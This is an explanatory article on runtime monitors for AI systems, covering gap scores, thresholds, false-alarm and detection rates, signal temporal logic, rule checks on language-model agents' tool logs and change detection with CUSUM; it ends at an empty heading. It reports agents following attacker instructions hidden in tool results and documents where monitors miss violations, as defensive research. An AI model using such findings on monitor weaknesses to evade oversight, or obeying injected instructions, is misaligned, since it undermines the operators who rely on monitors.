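# Comparing actual and desired behaviour of AI systems: metrics for deciding when a monitor should raise a warning

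## What a monitor compares and how it can be wrong

A runtime monitor watches an AI system while people use it and raises a warning when the system's behaviour departs from what they asked of it. Testing before release covers only the situations the testers thought of, and a system in use encounters others. Engineers attach monitors to image classifiers, robots and language-model agents, programs that use a text-generating model to call software tools and act on the results. For machine vision, the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) defines a monitor's purpose as detecting unsafe predictions and taking corrective action before they lead to a catastrophe.

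A monitor has to compare what a system did with what it should have done, and needs a rule for how large a difference justifies a warning.

### The parts of a monitor

Suppose a company lets a language-model agent answer customers' refund requests, but tells it never to refund more than $200 without a manager's approval. The agent is the system, and the instruction is the constraint, which states what the system must or must not do. A constraint can be a logical formula, a social norm or a policy in ordinary words. Behaviour that breaks a constraint is a violation.

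The monitor works from an observation of the system, which may consist of messages, tool calls, sensor readings, or activations (the intermediate numbers a neural network computes while producing its output). No later step can recover information missing from the observation. For example, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers, where success depends on the final state of a database. An agent that finished the task and an agent that gave up can both end with the same polite hand-off to a human, so it may not be possible to distinguish them from the transcript.

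The monitor uses the observation to compute a gap score, a number that expresses how far the behaviour is from what the company wants. For the refund rule, the score could be the number of dollars above the limit. Most constraints have no such obvious measure. Naagarajan and Streif recorded the agent's activations at every step, averaged those from successful runs, and measured how many standard deviations each step of a new run was from that average. They used the most unusual step's score as the score for the whole run. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, scored text while a model was still writing it, by having a second model estimate the probability that the output so far was safe. Low values indicate danger on this scale, whereas high values do on the other two, so anyone comparing papers has to check the direction before assuming that a higher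 threshold means fewer warnings.

The threshold is the gap score at which the monitor warns. Developers commonly set it using calibration data, which are labelled cases that they keep separate from training and testing. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor applies the same threshold at every step and warns the first time the score crosses it.

A warning then triggers an intervention, such as halting the output, passing it to a stronger checker or asking a human to review it. The choice is harder for robots, because a robot that stops at once while balancing or carrying a load may cause an accident. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists five things engineers should record for each condition they monitor: the constraint or assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or body with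 authority to resolve the event. Laboratory studies can easily omit the last two, because researchers can score warnings without anyone acting on them.

### Representing intended behaviour and comparing with it

In Onnes's *Monitoring AI systems* (2022), humans turn their expectations of an AI system into prescriptions, and a monitor checks the system's output against them and flags whatever does not fit. Some expectations are local. A system that recommends treatments may learn from the records of several hospitals and then be used in one with its own protocols. Its recommendations can be accurate by the standard of its training and still differ from that hospital's protocols. Humans choose the prescriptions, and Onnes calls monitoring "a technical operation devoid of assigning value". If a bank wants its automated loan decisions to be fair, for example, somebody has to define fairness before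 a monitor can look for unfairness.

This leaves a designer with two questions: how to represent the intended behaviour, and how to compare the observed behaviour with it.

One way to represent intended behaviour is to fit a model to data on normal behaviour, as credit card fraud detection does. Onnes objects that such a model describes what usually happens, while the monitor needs a model of what ought to happen. A model fitted to the same process would also closely resemble the system being monitored, so it would add little. Onnes therefore proposes that people build a model from the prescriptions themselves. The objection is strongest when the data mix good behaviour with bad. Naagarajan and Streif's reference contains only successful runs, so it already reflects some judgement about what is acceptable, although this kind of monitor can still wrongly flag an unusual way of doing the job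 as a failure. Using prescriptions also has a weakness, because they only narrow down the intended behaviour, and the monitor ends up comparing the output with a range of possible intentions.

The simplest measure Onnes discusses is the probability of the observed case, with unlikely outputs treated as suspicious. But the more possible outputs there are, the less probable each one tends to be, and in a rich enough setting every output is improbable, including the good ones. Conflict measures address this by measuring how well the values within one case fit together. Other measures compare two whole probability distributions, one for the system and one for the intended behaviour. The standard example is relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Computing it requires either running both models on every possible outcome or having full access to the system's internals, so a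 monitor that sees only one output at a time cannot compute it. Onnes's paper is a conceptual analysis and tests none of these measures. It does separate the choice of representation from the choice of comparison. A designer can easily make both choices at once without noticing, and even a good comparison will measure the wrong gap if the representation is wrong.

### Two errors and how often they happen

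A monitor can warn about acceptable behaviour, which is a false alarm, or stay silent about a violation, which is a missed violation. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases on which the monitor warns. The detection rate is the share of violations on which it warns, and the remaining violations are the missed ones. (Many papers call the detection rate recall, power or the true-positive rate, and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate.)

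Developers measure each rate within one group of cases, so neither depends on how common violations are. The person who receives a warning wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be correct. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and it does depend on the base rate, the share of all cases that are violations. With D for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate,

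precision = (D × b) / (D × b + F × (1 − b)).

Suppose the refund agent does 100,000 tasks a day and breaks the rule in 100 of them, a base rate of 0.1%. The company installs a monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Monitor warns | Monitor is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that break the rule | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Tasks that keep the rule | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
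| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The monitor raises 1,094 warnings, of which 95 are correct, so its precision is 8.7%, even though its detection and false-alarm rates both sounded good. Catching all 100 violations at the same false-alarm rate would raise precision to only 9.1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 49%.

A monitor with a precision of 8.7% can still be useful. Staff who review only the 1,094 flagged tasks, rather than all 100,000, will find 95 of the 100 violations. A task that raised no warning has about one chance in 20,000 of being a violation, compared with one in 1,000 for a task picked at random. Low precision matters most when a warning triggers a disruptive or automatic action, such as blocking a customer's refund.

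The tendency to overlook the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security, where monitors look for break-ins in system logs. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so that one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a monitor that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were assumptions. An installation with more attacks would have a larger share of real alarms, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare violation. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep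 Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) re-examined the problem and concluded that it persisted and that the field had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

Published precision figures can overstate how precise a monitor will be in real use, because test sets usually contain a far higher share of violations. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's test sets, the agent failed in 87% of runs, and their combined detector had a precision of 98% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. They calculated that the same detector's precision would fall to 25% if the agent failed in 5% of runs, and to 6% if it failed in 1%.

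### What moving the threshold does

One score can yield many different monitors, depending on the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor warn on more cases, generally including both violations it used to miss and acceptable tasks it used to pass. Both rates are 100% if the monitor always warns and zero if it never does. Each threshold gives a pair of rates, called its operating point, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all of these pairs.

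Naagarajan and Streif reported that their combined detector caught 57.6% of failures when allowed to flag 5% of good runs, 63.2% at 10%, and 70.8% at 20%. As the limit rises, each extra detection brings more false alarms. With these rates on the refund agent's 100,000 tasks, going from 5% to 10% would add almost 5,000 false alarms a day and catch five or six more violations.

The right threshold for a warning depends on what the warning triggers. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that warns when a programming agent loops too often. With a high threshold, it caught 11.3% of failures and raised no false alarms on the test runs, which the paper describes as suitable for resetting the agent automatically. With a lower threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures with a precision of 86.4%, which the paper describes as good enough for alerting a human operator. Both settings use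 the same score, so the first result alone could make the monitor look very weak.

Researchers who want to compare scores without choosing a threshold usually report the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen acceptable case, with ties counting half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC is a convenient measure of how well a score ranks cases, and it doesn't depend on the base rate.

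AUROC can mislead an operator who must choose a single threshold. If every violation scores higher than 92% of acceptable cases and lower than the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, which most papers would present as a strong result. But a threshold that permits false alarms on 5% of acceptable cases is higher than every violation's score, so the monitor catches none of them.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that used an agent's activations to predict whether the agent would follow an attacker's instructions hidden in tool results. The AUROC over individual attempts was 0.92. At the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5% of cases, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the attacker at least once. Gao had required 40 such cases in advance and labels the test as short of support, so the result is a poor estimate of how this monitor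 would perform elsewhere, but it does show that a monitor with a high AUROC can fail at a given threshold.

### The unit of counting and the delay

A false-alarm rate means little without its denominator, which might be steps, tool calls, whole tasks or days. If a task has n independent chances for a false alarm, each with probability p, Gao gives the probability of at least one as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate of 5% per step becomes 40% per task over ten steps and 64% over twenty. Steps in the same run tend to resemble one another, so the true figure may be lower. Without knowing how the steps depend on each other, one can say only that the ten-step figure lies between 5% and 50%.

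The refund example counted false alarms per task. If the monitor's 1% false alarm rate had applied to each step, and each task took ten independent steps, the monitor would wrongly flag about 9,550 tasks a day instead of 999.

Detection delay is how long after a violation begins, or how far into a run, the warning comes. Schirmer and colleagues measured it as the fraction of a run's steps completed when the monitor correctly warned. On mathematics problems, their single-threshold monitors flagged a model's wrong solutions about halfway through on average. This average excludes missed violations, so a monitor that catches only the blatant early cases will look fast, and the delay needs reading alongside the detection rate. Whether a warning is late also depends on the intervention. If the refund agent has already sent the money, a correct warning can help accountants but cannot prevent the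 payment. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the same point about detecting an anomaly too late for a safe response.

### Views on the score and the threshold

Designers hold four main views on what the gap score should measure: the distance between the behaviour and a written rule, the departure from the system's usual behaviour, the conflict between an output and a model of what is acceptable in its context, or the score that a learned judge assigns. There are two views on where to set the threshold, and Gao writes both as formulas. Under the first, the operator fixes a permitted false-alarm rate and chooses the threshold that detects the most violations within it. Under the second, the operator assigns a value to each detection and a penalty to each false alarm, then chooses the threshold with the highest net value after subtracting the cost of running the monitor.

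## Measuring how far behaviour is from a written rule

Engineers who monitor cars, aircraft and robots often write the rule in a formal language and have a program compute the gap score from it. A positive score means the behaviour kept the rule, a negative score means it broke the rule, and zero is the boundary. Most other gap scores have no built-in boundary. If an agent's activations are 3.1 standard deviations from their usual average, for example, engineers need labelled cases to tell whether that is a lot.

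If the readings are accurate and the formula expresses what its author meant, a monitor that waits for a run to end and warns on every score below zero will raise no false alarms and miss no violations. It also needs no calibration data, because the threshold follows from the rule. In *RTAMT*, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) present a software library that turns formal rules into monitors for robots and other physical systems. They argue that such systems have become too complex for engineers to prove safe in advance, so engineers need a rigorous way to find violations during operation and switch to a safe fallback. The difficulties are getting accurate readings, writing a formula that expresses the intended rule, and deciding what the monitor should do before the run ends.

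### From a rule to a number

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a widely used language for such rules. It describes signals, quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. Its smallest building block is a predicate, a numerical condition at a single moment, such as "the gap minus 5 metres is greater than zero". Users combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually", which apply over a stated window of time.

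The gap score in STL is the robustness degree, written ρ. Its definition follows the structure of the rule:

| Rule | Robustness degree at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) > 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not A | −ρ(A, t) |
| A and B | min(ρ(A, t), ρ(B, t)) |
| A or B | max(ρ(A, t), ρ(B, t)) |
| always A | the minimum of ρ(A, t′) over every time t′ in the window |
| eventually A | the maximum of ρ(A, t′) over every time t′ in the window |

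"And" takes the smaller value because both conditions must hold, so the one closer to failing sets the margin. "Or" takes the larger value because one satisfied condition is enough. "Always" works like "and" applied over time, so it takes the smallest value in the period, while "eventually" works like "or" and takes the largest.

A car under the rule "always keep a gap of at least 5 metres" records gaps of 9, 7, 5.5 and 6 metres. Its margins are 4, 2, 0.5 and 1 metres, and the smallest gives a robustness degree of +0.5. If the third gap were 4.2 metres, the degree would be −0.8. Under the rule "eventually have a gap of at least 8 metres", the original run has a degree of +1, because "eventually" uses the largest margin and the first gap exceeds 8 metres by 1 metre.

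Yamaguchi and colleagues give a similar example with a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run scores +0.048 and another scores −0.198. A yes-or-no check would also distinguish the two runs, but would not show how close the first came to the limit.

The refund agent's rule from earlier can be scored the same way. The agent must keep each refund to $200 or have a manager's approval, so the degree is the larger of two values, one for the amount and one for the approval. The value for the amount is 200 minus the refund amount. Approval is either present or absent, so it is usually scored as plus infinity when present and minus infinity when absent. An unapproved refund of $180 then scores +20 and an unapproved refund of $260 scores −60, while an approved refund of any size scores plus infinity.

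### Judging a run before it ends

These definitions assume a complete recording, but a monitor has to decide while the system is still running. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) replaces the single score with an interval, which runs from the worst to the best score the run could still end with, however the signal continues.

Suppose the gap rule covers four readings and the sensor can return any value from 0 to 100 metres. A future reading could then have any margin from −5 to +95 metres. The table shows two runs that differ only in their third reading.

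| Reading | Gap in run A | Interval for run A | Gap in run B | Interval for run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −5 to 4 | 9 | −5 to 4 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 to 2 | 7 | −5 to 2 |
| 3 | 5.5 | −5 to 0.5 | 4.2 | −5 to −0.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | −0.8 |

In run B, the upper bound falls below zero at the third reading, so a violation is certain whatever the later readings are. A lower bound below zero means only that some continuation would break the rule. This is not very informative for an "always" rule, because the lower bound stays at its floor until the run ends, as *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) points out for its own example. A monitor that warned on the lower bound would therefore warn at the first reading of every run. Warning on the upper bound instead would avoid false alarms, but the warning would come only once the car was already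 too close.

A designer can choose something in between, for example by warning when the upper bound drops below 2.5 metres. This monitor warns about run B at the second reading, one reading before the violation, but it also warns about run A, which never breaks the rule. The two runs are identical up to that point, so a monitor that measures only the gap can't warn early about one and not the other. To distinguish them, it would need more information, such as how fast the car ahead is braking.

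Rules containing "eventually" delay warnings for a different reason. If a car must brake within five seconds of a signal, nobody can be certain that it has failed until the five seconds are over. The RTAMT library therefore postpones evaluating rules about the future until the end of the rule's time window, when it has all the readings. With the library's faster implementation, computing the score adds little to the wait. *RTAMT* (Ničković and Yamaguchi, 2020), the first paper on the library, reports that a single update for a window of a million readings took 0.046 seconds with that implementation and 72 seconds with the slower one.

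Certainty about a violation is still useful in simulation, where a violation does no harm. Deshmukh and colleagues used the interval to stop simulations as soon as the verdict could no longer change, which saved 10–20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments.

### Forecasting the score

The interval's lower bound is very pessimistic because it counts every possible continuation, however unlikely. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) forecast the likely continuations instead. Their larger test case was a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, steered by a neural network that estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. One rule limited the aircraft's distance from the centreline to 5 metres, and another limited its heading error to 5 degrees. They computed the score as the actual value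 minus the limit, so a positive score indicates a violation, the opposite of the sign convention for the robustness degree.

The monitor took the recent scores, the network's recent outputs and conditions such as cloud cover, and forecast the score over the next three seconds. Sharifi and colleagues chose three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over. The forecast was a probability distribution, so the monitor could act on the median or on a more cautious value, such as the 99.5th percentile, which the true score should exceed only once in 200 cases. The best of their four forecasting models gave these results:

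| Rule | Forecast value used | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Distance | 99.5th percentile | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| Heading | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Heading | 99.5th percentile | 93.2% | 30.8% |

For the heading rule, the cautious setting cut the average number of missed violations from 867 to 154 but raised the number of false alarms from 345 to 4,809. The rule defined the zero point, but someone still had to choose how much caution to apply. Like the 2.5-metre margin, that choice traded late warnings against needless ones.

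The distance results were much better, but they may overstate how well the method works. Distance violations appeared in 52% of the recorded scenarios, compared with 22% for heading violations, and a higher base rate raises precision. In many runs the aircraft also settled into a path more than 5 metres to one side of the real line and stayed on it. A violation that has already lasted several seconds should be easy to forecast, and a warning about it comes too late to prevent it. When Sharifi and colleagues extended the forecast from three seconds to twelve, the best overall accuracy fell.

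### Problems with the minimum

The robustness degree of a rule with several conditions is the smallest of their margins, which can be in different units. Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 5 metres and also stay at least 2 seconds from a collision at its current speed. If it has 0.5 metres and 0.4 seconds to spare, the degree is 0.4, which comes from the time condition. If an engineer records distance in kilometres, the gap margin becomes 0.0005 and determines the degree instead. Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units, but it gives 0.1 for the gap and 0.2 for the time, so the gap again determines the degree.

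All three versions are positive, and no change of units can turn a kept rule into a broken one. The choice of units therefore matters little to an operator who warns only at zero. An operator who wants early warnings must warn at some margin above zero, and that margin depends on a scale the designer chose, because the logic does not supply one.

The score can also reflect the system's inputs rather than its behaviour. Yamaguchi and colleagues consider a rule under which, whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time steps. In one of their examples, the request exceeds its trigger level by 1 and the grant falls short by 2. The robustness degree is −1, not −2, because the smallest change that would satisfy the rule is to lower the request below its trigger level. In another example, the run scores +1 only because no request arrives. The library offers a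 variant of STL in which the author marks each variable as an input or an output. It can hold the inputs fixed and measure only the outputs, which gives −2 in the first case and plus infinity in the second. This is usually the better measure for a monitor of an AI system, since the operator wants to know how well the system responded to its circumstances.

One violation can also hide later ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. It exceeds the limit from time 20 to 35, reaching 5 over by time 30, and exceeds it again from 40 to 45. The upper bound of the robustness interval falls to −5 at time 30 and stays there, because a minimum over the whole run can never rise. The operator cannot tell from this bound that the first violation ended or that a second one began.

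Their remedy, causation monitoring, checks at each moment whether the current value contributes to breaking the rule, and how far it is from doing so. For a simple "always" rule, the causation score is the current margin. With gaps of 9, 4.2, 6 and 4.6 metres, the upper bound would be 4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.8. The causation score would be 4, −0.8, 1 and −0.4, which shows both violations and the recovery between them.

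The method is more useful for compound rules. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the rule that a vehicle must start slowing within 5 time units whenever its speed exceeds 10. The vehicle breaks the rule at time 25 and starts slowing at time 30. The causation score is −3 at time 30 and +5 at time 35, so the operator can see that the driver or controller has responded. The operator loses nothing by switching to the causation score, because its lowest value so far always equals the upper bound of the ordinary interval. An older remedy, resetting the monitor after a violation, separates the two speeding episodes but does not show the speed easing within one. These differences don't matter if the first warning stops the vehicle, because there are then no later violations for the ordinary interval to hide.

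The guarantee of no errors also required accurate readings, which a monitor may not have. In the taxiing example, Sharifi and colleagues computed their scores from the aircraft's true position, which the simulator provided. A monitor that relied on the neural network's own estimate would have measured the distance to the imaginary line and found it close to zero. Even with a correct formula and exact arithmetic, it would have reported a margin of nearly 5 metres while the aircraft was more than 5 metres off course. A monitor of this kind needs measurements that do not fail when the system does.

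A formula can also misstate the requirement it is meant to express. Ničković and Yamaguchi state a requirement that two robots never come closer than a minimum distance, but they print a formula in which the distance must always be *less* than a limit. This is probably a misprint, but taken literally it would give the best scores to robots that were touching. The score comes with no labelled cases to check it against, so a mistake like this could survive until someone noticed that the warnings were backwards.

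### Rules for language-model agents

Most constraints on a language-model agent concern events rather than quantities, such as whether the agent asked for approval before it deleted a file. Since 2025, several groups have checked temporal rules of this kind against agents' logs of tool calls, usually using logics related to STL that return only true or false. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) treats a log as either compliant or not, and proves that if the log so far complies with the rules, any tool call that its system returns will keep the log compliant.

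If a monitor reports only whether a rule was broken, and not by how much, the operator has no threshold to adjust. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting data or transferring money. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks and in 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123). The recordings contained no approvals, so every risky action broke a rule, and the monitor only detected whether the agent had taken a listed type of action. The benchmark is partly at fault, because it gives the user no turn in which to approve anything. They also examined recordings from τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers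 under a policy that requires confirmation, and found that in 52.5% of runs the agent had explicit permission before it changed anything.

They had to write a different rule to get a different operating point. For banking tasks, they replaced the rule against any unapproved transfer with a rule against transfers to a payee who had never appeared in the account's records. The share of harmless banking runs that triggered a warning fell from 44% to 24%, measured on only 25 runs, and detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs with various models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because it triggers a warning only where the broader rule does. Rewriting the rule takes more work than moving a threshold, but it also specifies what makes a transfer suspicious, which a threshold cannot do.

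Among 1,931 successful attacks on one model, one of the rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4%, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. The early warnings came a median of one tool call before the final harmful call. Some of them may have been coincidental, because a rule that reacts to types of action can fire on an ordinary step of the user's own task before the attack begins.

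Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, bring back a number by counting rules. Each rule is still true or false for a given log, and each has a weight that the designer chooses. The compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

Suppose the refund agent has ten rules of equal weight and breaks only the one about approval. It scores 0.9 whether it refunded $201 or $20,000, because "degree" here measures how much of the rulebook the agent followed, not how badly it broke any one rule. The threshold for violation also moves from zero to one. An agent that keeps every rule scores 1 whether it kept them easily or narrowly, so the score cannot show near misses or give the early warning that a shrinking gap does.

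Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the weights affect the result a great deal. With equal weights, one early arithmetic mistake could break every later rule that depended on the answer, lowering the score even if the agent had followed the procedure. They therefore gave less weight to rules about exact values and about 73% of the total to rules about the order and number of calls. That is sensible for their synthetic tasks, but a bank might well care more about exact values. Their method also has the same delay as STL has with "eventually". If a rule requires every opened file to be closed at some point, the monitor cannot detect a violation until the run ends, so they don't check such rules during a run.

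Some rules for agents contain a quantity. Kekatos and colleagues wrote artificial logs to test a rule that an agent may export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent. An export 12 hours after consent passed, and one 48 hours after consent failed. Their monitor returned only these verdicts, but it would be easy to define a margin as the time left before the limit, which would be +12 hours for the first export and −24 hours for the second. Other quantities need a more expressive rule language. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that true-or-false logic about the past cannot directly express a limit on a rate over a rolling window, because it has no way to add things up.

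Many of the things people want from a language model concern the meaning of its text, which these rules check poorly. Kekatos and colleagues ran their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved leaked private information, false claims or dangerous advice, and the sequence of actions in such cases can look normal.

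One way round this is to have a language model translate text into events that a formal rule can use. In *MENTOR* (2026), a labelling model turns the agent's task and some of the tool outputs from ordinary language into events that temporal rules can refer to. The system then blocks calls that would break the rules and advises the agent on what to do instead. TemporalGuard, which *SoK* describes, turns chat messages into true-or-false statements and checks rules about the past against them. The check is exact, but it relies on the labels being correct. If the labelling model records that a manager approved a refund when the manager only asked about it, a rule requiring approval will be satisfied and the monitor will let the payment through.

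## Measuring how unusual behaviour is

A monitor that checks written rules cannot warn about a failure that no rule covers. An operator can instead record how the system behaves when it is working well, and have the monitor warn when behaviour departs from that record. This requires only examples of normal behaviour, which are usually plentiful, and not a formula or a list of possible failures.

Measuring how unusual behaviour is requires no labels from the period of use. When an image classifier is running in a hospital, the monitor doesn't have the correct label for each image, so it can't measure accuracy directly. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring substitutes, such as how far the incoming data have moved from the training data. A neural network's test results hold only for data like the test data. In one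 study the paper cites, systems that find polyps in medical images found significantly fewer when the clinic or the lighting changed. A shift in the data therefore weakens the evidence that a system works, even before anyone has found an error.

### Scoring a single case

The simplest score is how improbable a case is under a model of normal behaviour. Engineers usually take the negative logarithm of the probability, so that rarer cases get higher scores. A case with a probability of one in 100 scores 4.6, and a case with a probability of one in 10,000 scores 9.2.

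Onnes objected to this score because every output is improbable when there are enough possible outputs. One response is to use a conflict measure such as Jensen's. A cruder one is to compare a case's score with the scores of normal cases. If normal runs of an agent score between 40 and 60, a run that scores 55 is not unusual, even if its probability is very small.

Likelihood can also rank cases badly. Suppose an agent normally asks the customer a clarifying question in 10% of tasks. The most probable record of 100 tasks is the one with no questions, which has a probability of about one in 38,000. Any particular record with ten questions is billions of times less probable, because the probability of asking ten questions is shared among all the ways to place them in 100 tasks. A likelihood score would therefore rank the record with no questions as the most normal, when it probably means that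 the agent has stopped asking. To detect this, the monitor has to compare how often the agent asks now with how often it used to ask.

### Comparing two distributions

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the distribution of normal behaviour and Q is the distribution of current behaviour,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome x. The logarithm is positive for outcomes that have become more common and negative for those that have become rarer, and the divergence is its average over current behaviour. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

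Suppose an agent used to break a rule in 1% of tasks and now breaks it in 3%. There are two outcomes, so

D = 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0330 − 0.0198 = 0.0132 nats.

The order matters. For a fall from 3% to 1%, the divergence is 0.0092 nats.

The example supplied both rates, but a monitor has to estimate them from the outcomes of many cases. Over 100 tasks, an agent with a 1% rate has about an 8% chance of breaking the rule three or more times, while an agent with a 3% rate has about a 19% chance of breaking it at most once. A hundred tasks are therefore too few to tell the two agents apart reliably.

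Free text is much harder, because most possible outputs never appear in the record of normal behaviour. If the monitor estimates probabilities by counting, any output missing from the record gets a probability of zero under P, which makes the divergence infinite. An analyst with full access to both systems could use the probabilities the models compute, but an outside operator usually can't. In practice, operators reduce each output to a category or a number, such as a refund amount or a toxicity score, and compare the distributions of those values. They then miss any change in the outputs that doesn't affect the category or number.

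Kullback–Leibler divergence also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If an agent that always refunded $50 starts refunding $51, the divergence is infinite, as it would be if the agent started refunding $5,000. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other, so it equals $1 in the first case and $4,950 in the second. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2022), in *RobTL*, use a version of it to measure how far an attack or disturbance pushes a physical system from its usual behaviour over time. They estimate the distance by simulating the system repeatedly, with and without the disturbance. When there are too few samples to settle whether a requirement holds, their method returns "unknown". An operator who can't rerun the system to get more samples must wait for enough cases to arrive.

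### Detecting a change as it happens

An operator could compare each batch of 100 tasks with the record, but every comparison is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways of detecting a change in a language model that grades other models' outputs. An ordinary statistical test, repeated over a rolling window, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams without a change from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

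Sequential change detection avoids this problem by treating the whole stream as one decision. The method updates its evidence after each observation, and the designer chooses a threshold that keeps false alarms far apart. Its best-known algorithm is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set it out as follows:

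1. After each observation, compute ℓ, the logarithm of its probability under the changed behaviour divided by its probability under normal behaviour.
2. Add ℓ to the running score W.
3. If W is below zero, set it to zero.
4. Warn when W reaches the threshold.

As a formula, the new score is max(0, W + ℓ).

For the agent whose rate might rise from 1% to 3%, a task that breaks the rule adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, to the score. A task that keeps the rule adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204. The score might develop like this:

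| What the agent does | Change in score | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule in 40 tasks | none, already at zero | 0 |
| Breaks the rule | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| Keeps the rule in 20 tasks | −0.41 | 0.69 |
| Breaks the rule | +1.10 | 1.79 |
| Keeps the rule in 60 tasks | −1.22 | 0.56 |
| Breaks the rule | +1.10 | 1.66 |

About 54 tasks without a violation cancel the increase in the score from one violation. At a rate of 1%, violations are about 100 tasks apart, so the score usually returns to zero between them. At 3%, they are about 33 tasks apart, and the score rises by an average of 0.0132 per task, which equals the divergence.

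The reset in step 3 lets the algorithm detect a change quickly. Without it, the score would fall to about −92 over 10,000 normal tasks, and after a change it would take about 7,000 tasks to climb back to zero.

CUSUM can detect changes that people can't see on a plot. Xie and colleagues simulated one such change, in which the average of a noisy signal rose by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation at the 500th sample. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the rise 60 samples later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

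### The price of fewer false alarms

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that CUSUM is close to the best possible method when false alarms are very rare. If T is the mean number of observations between false alarms, the average delay in detecting a change is approximately

delay ≈ ln(T) / D(Q‖P).

For the rise from 1% to 3%, allowing one false alarm per 10,000 tasks gives a delay of 9.21/0.0132, or about 700 tasks. Allowing one per 100,000 gives a delay of about 875. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 175 tasks because the formula uses the logarithm of T. An agent that does 100,000 tasks a day would complete 700 in about ten minutes and break the rule about 21 times, 14 more than normal.

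The size of the change matters far more:

| Rate rises from 1% to | Divergence (nats) | Delay, one false alarm per 10,000 tasks | Delay, one per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 8,400 tasks | 10,500 tasks |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 700 tasks | 875 tasks |
| 10% | 0.1445 | 64 tasks | 80 tasks |

These delays are first-order approximations, which leave out constants that matter at this scale. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.2, would in fact raise a false alarm less than once in a million tasks when the agent is behaving normally. A closer calculation suggests that a threshold of about 4.2 gives one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, with a delay of about 270 tasks rather than 700. The extra delay needed to cut false alarms tenfold hardly changes. Designers who need accurate figures can use the corrected approximation that Reynolds and Stoumbos published in 1999 for changes in a proportion. Reynolds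 and Stoumbos also found that updating the score after every item detects a change substantially faster than grouping them into batches.

### When the assumptions fail

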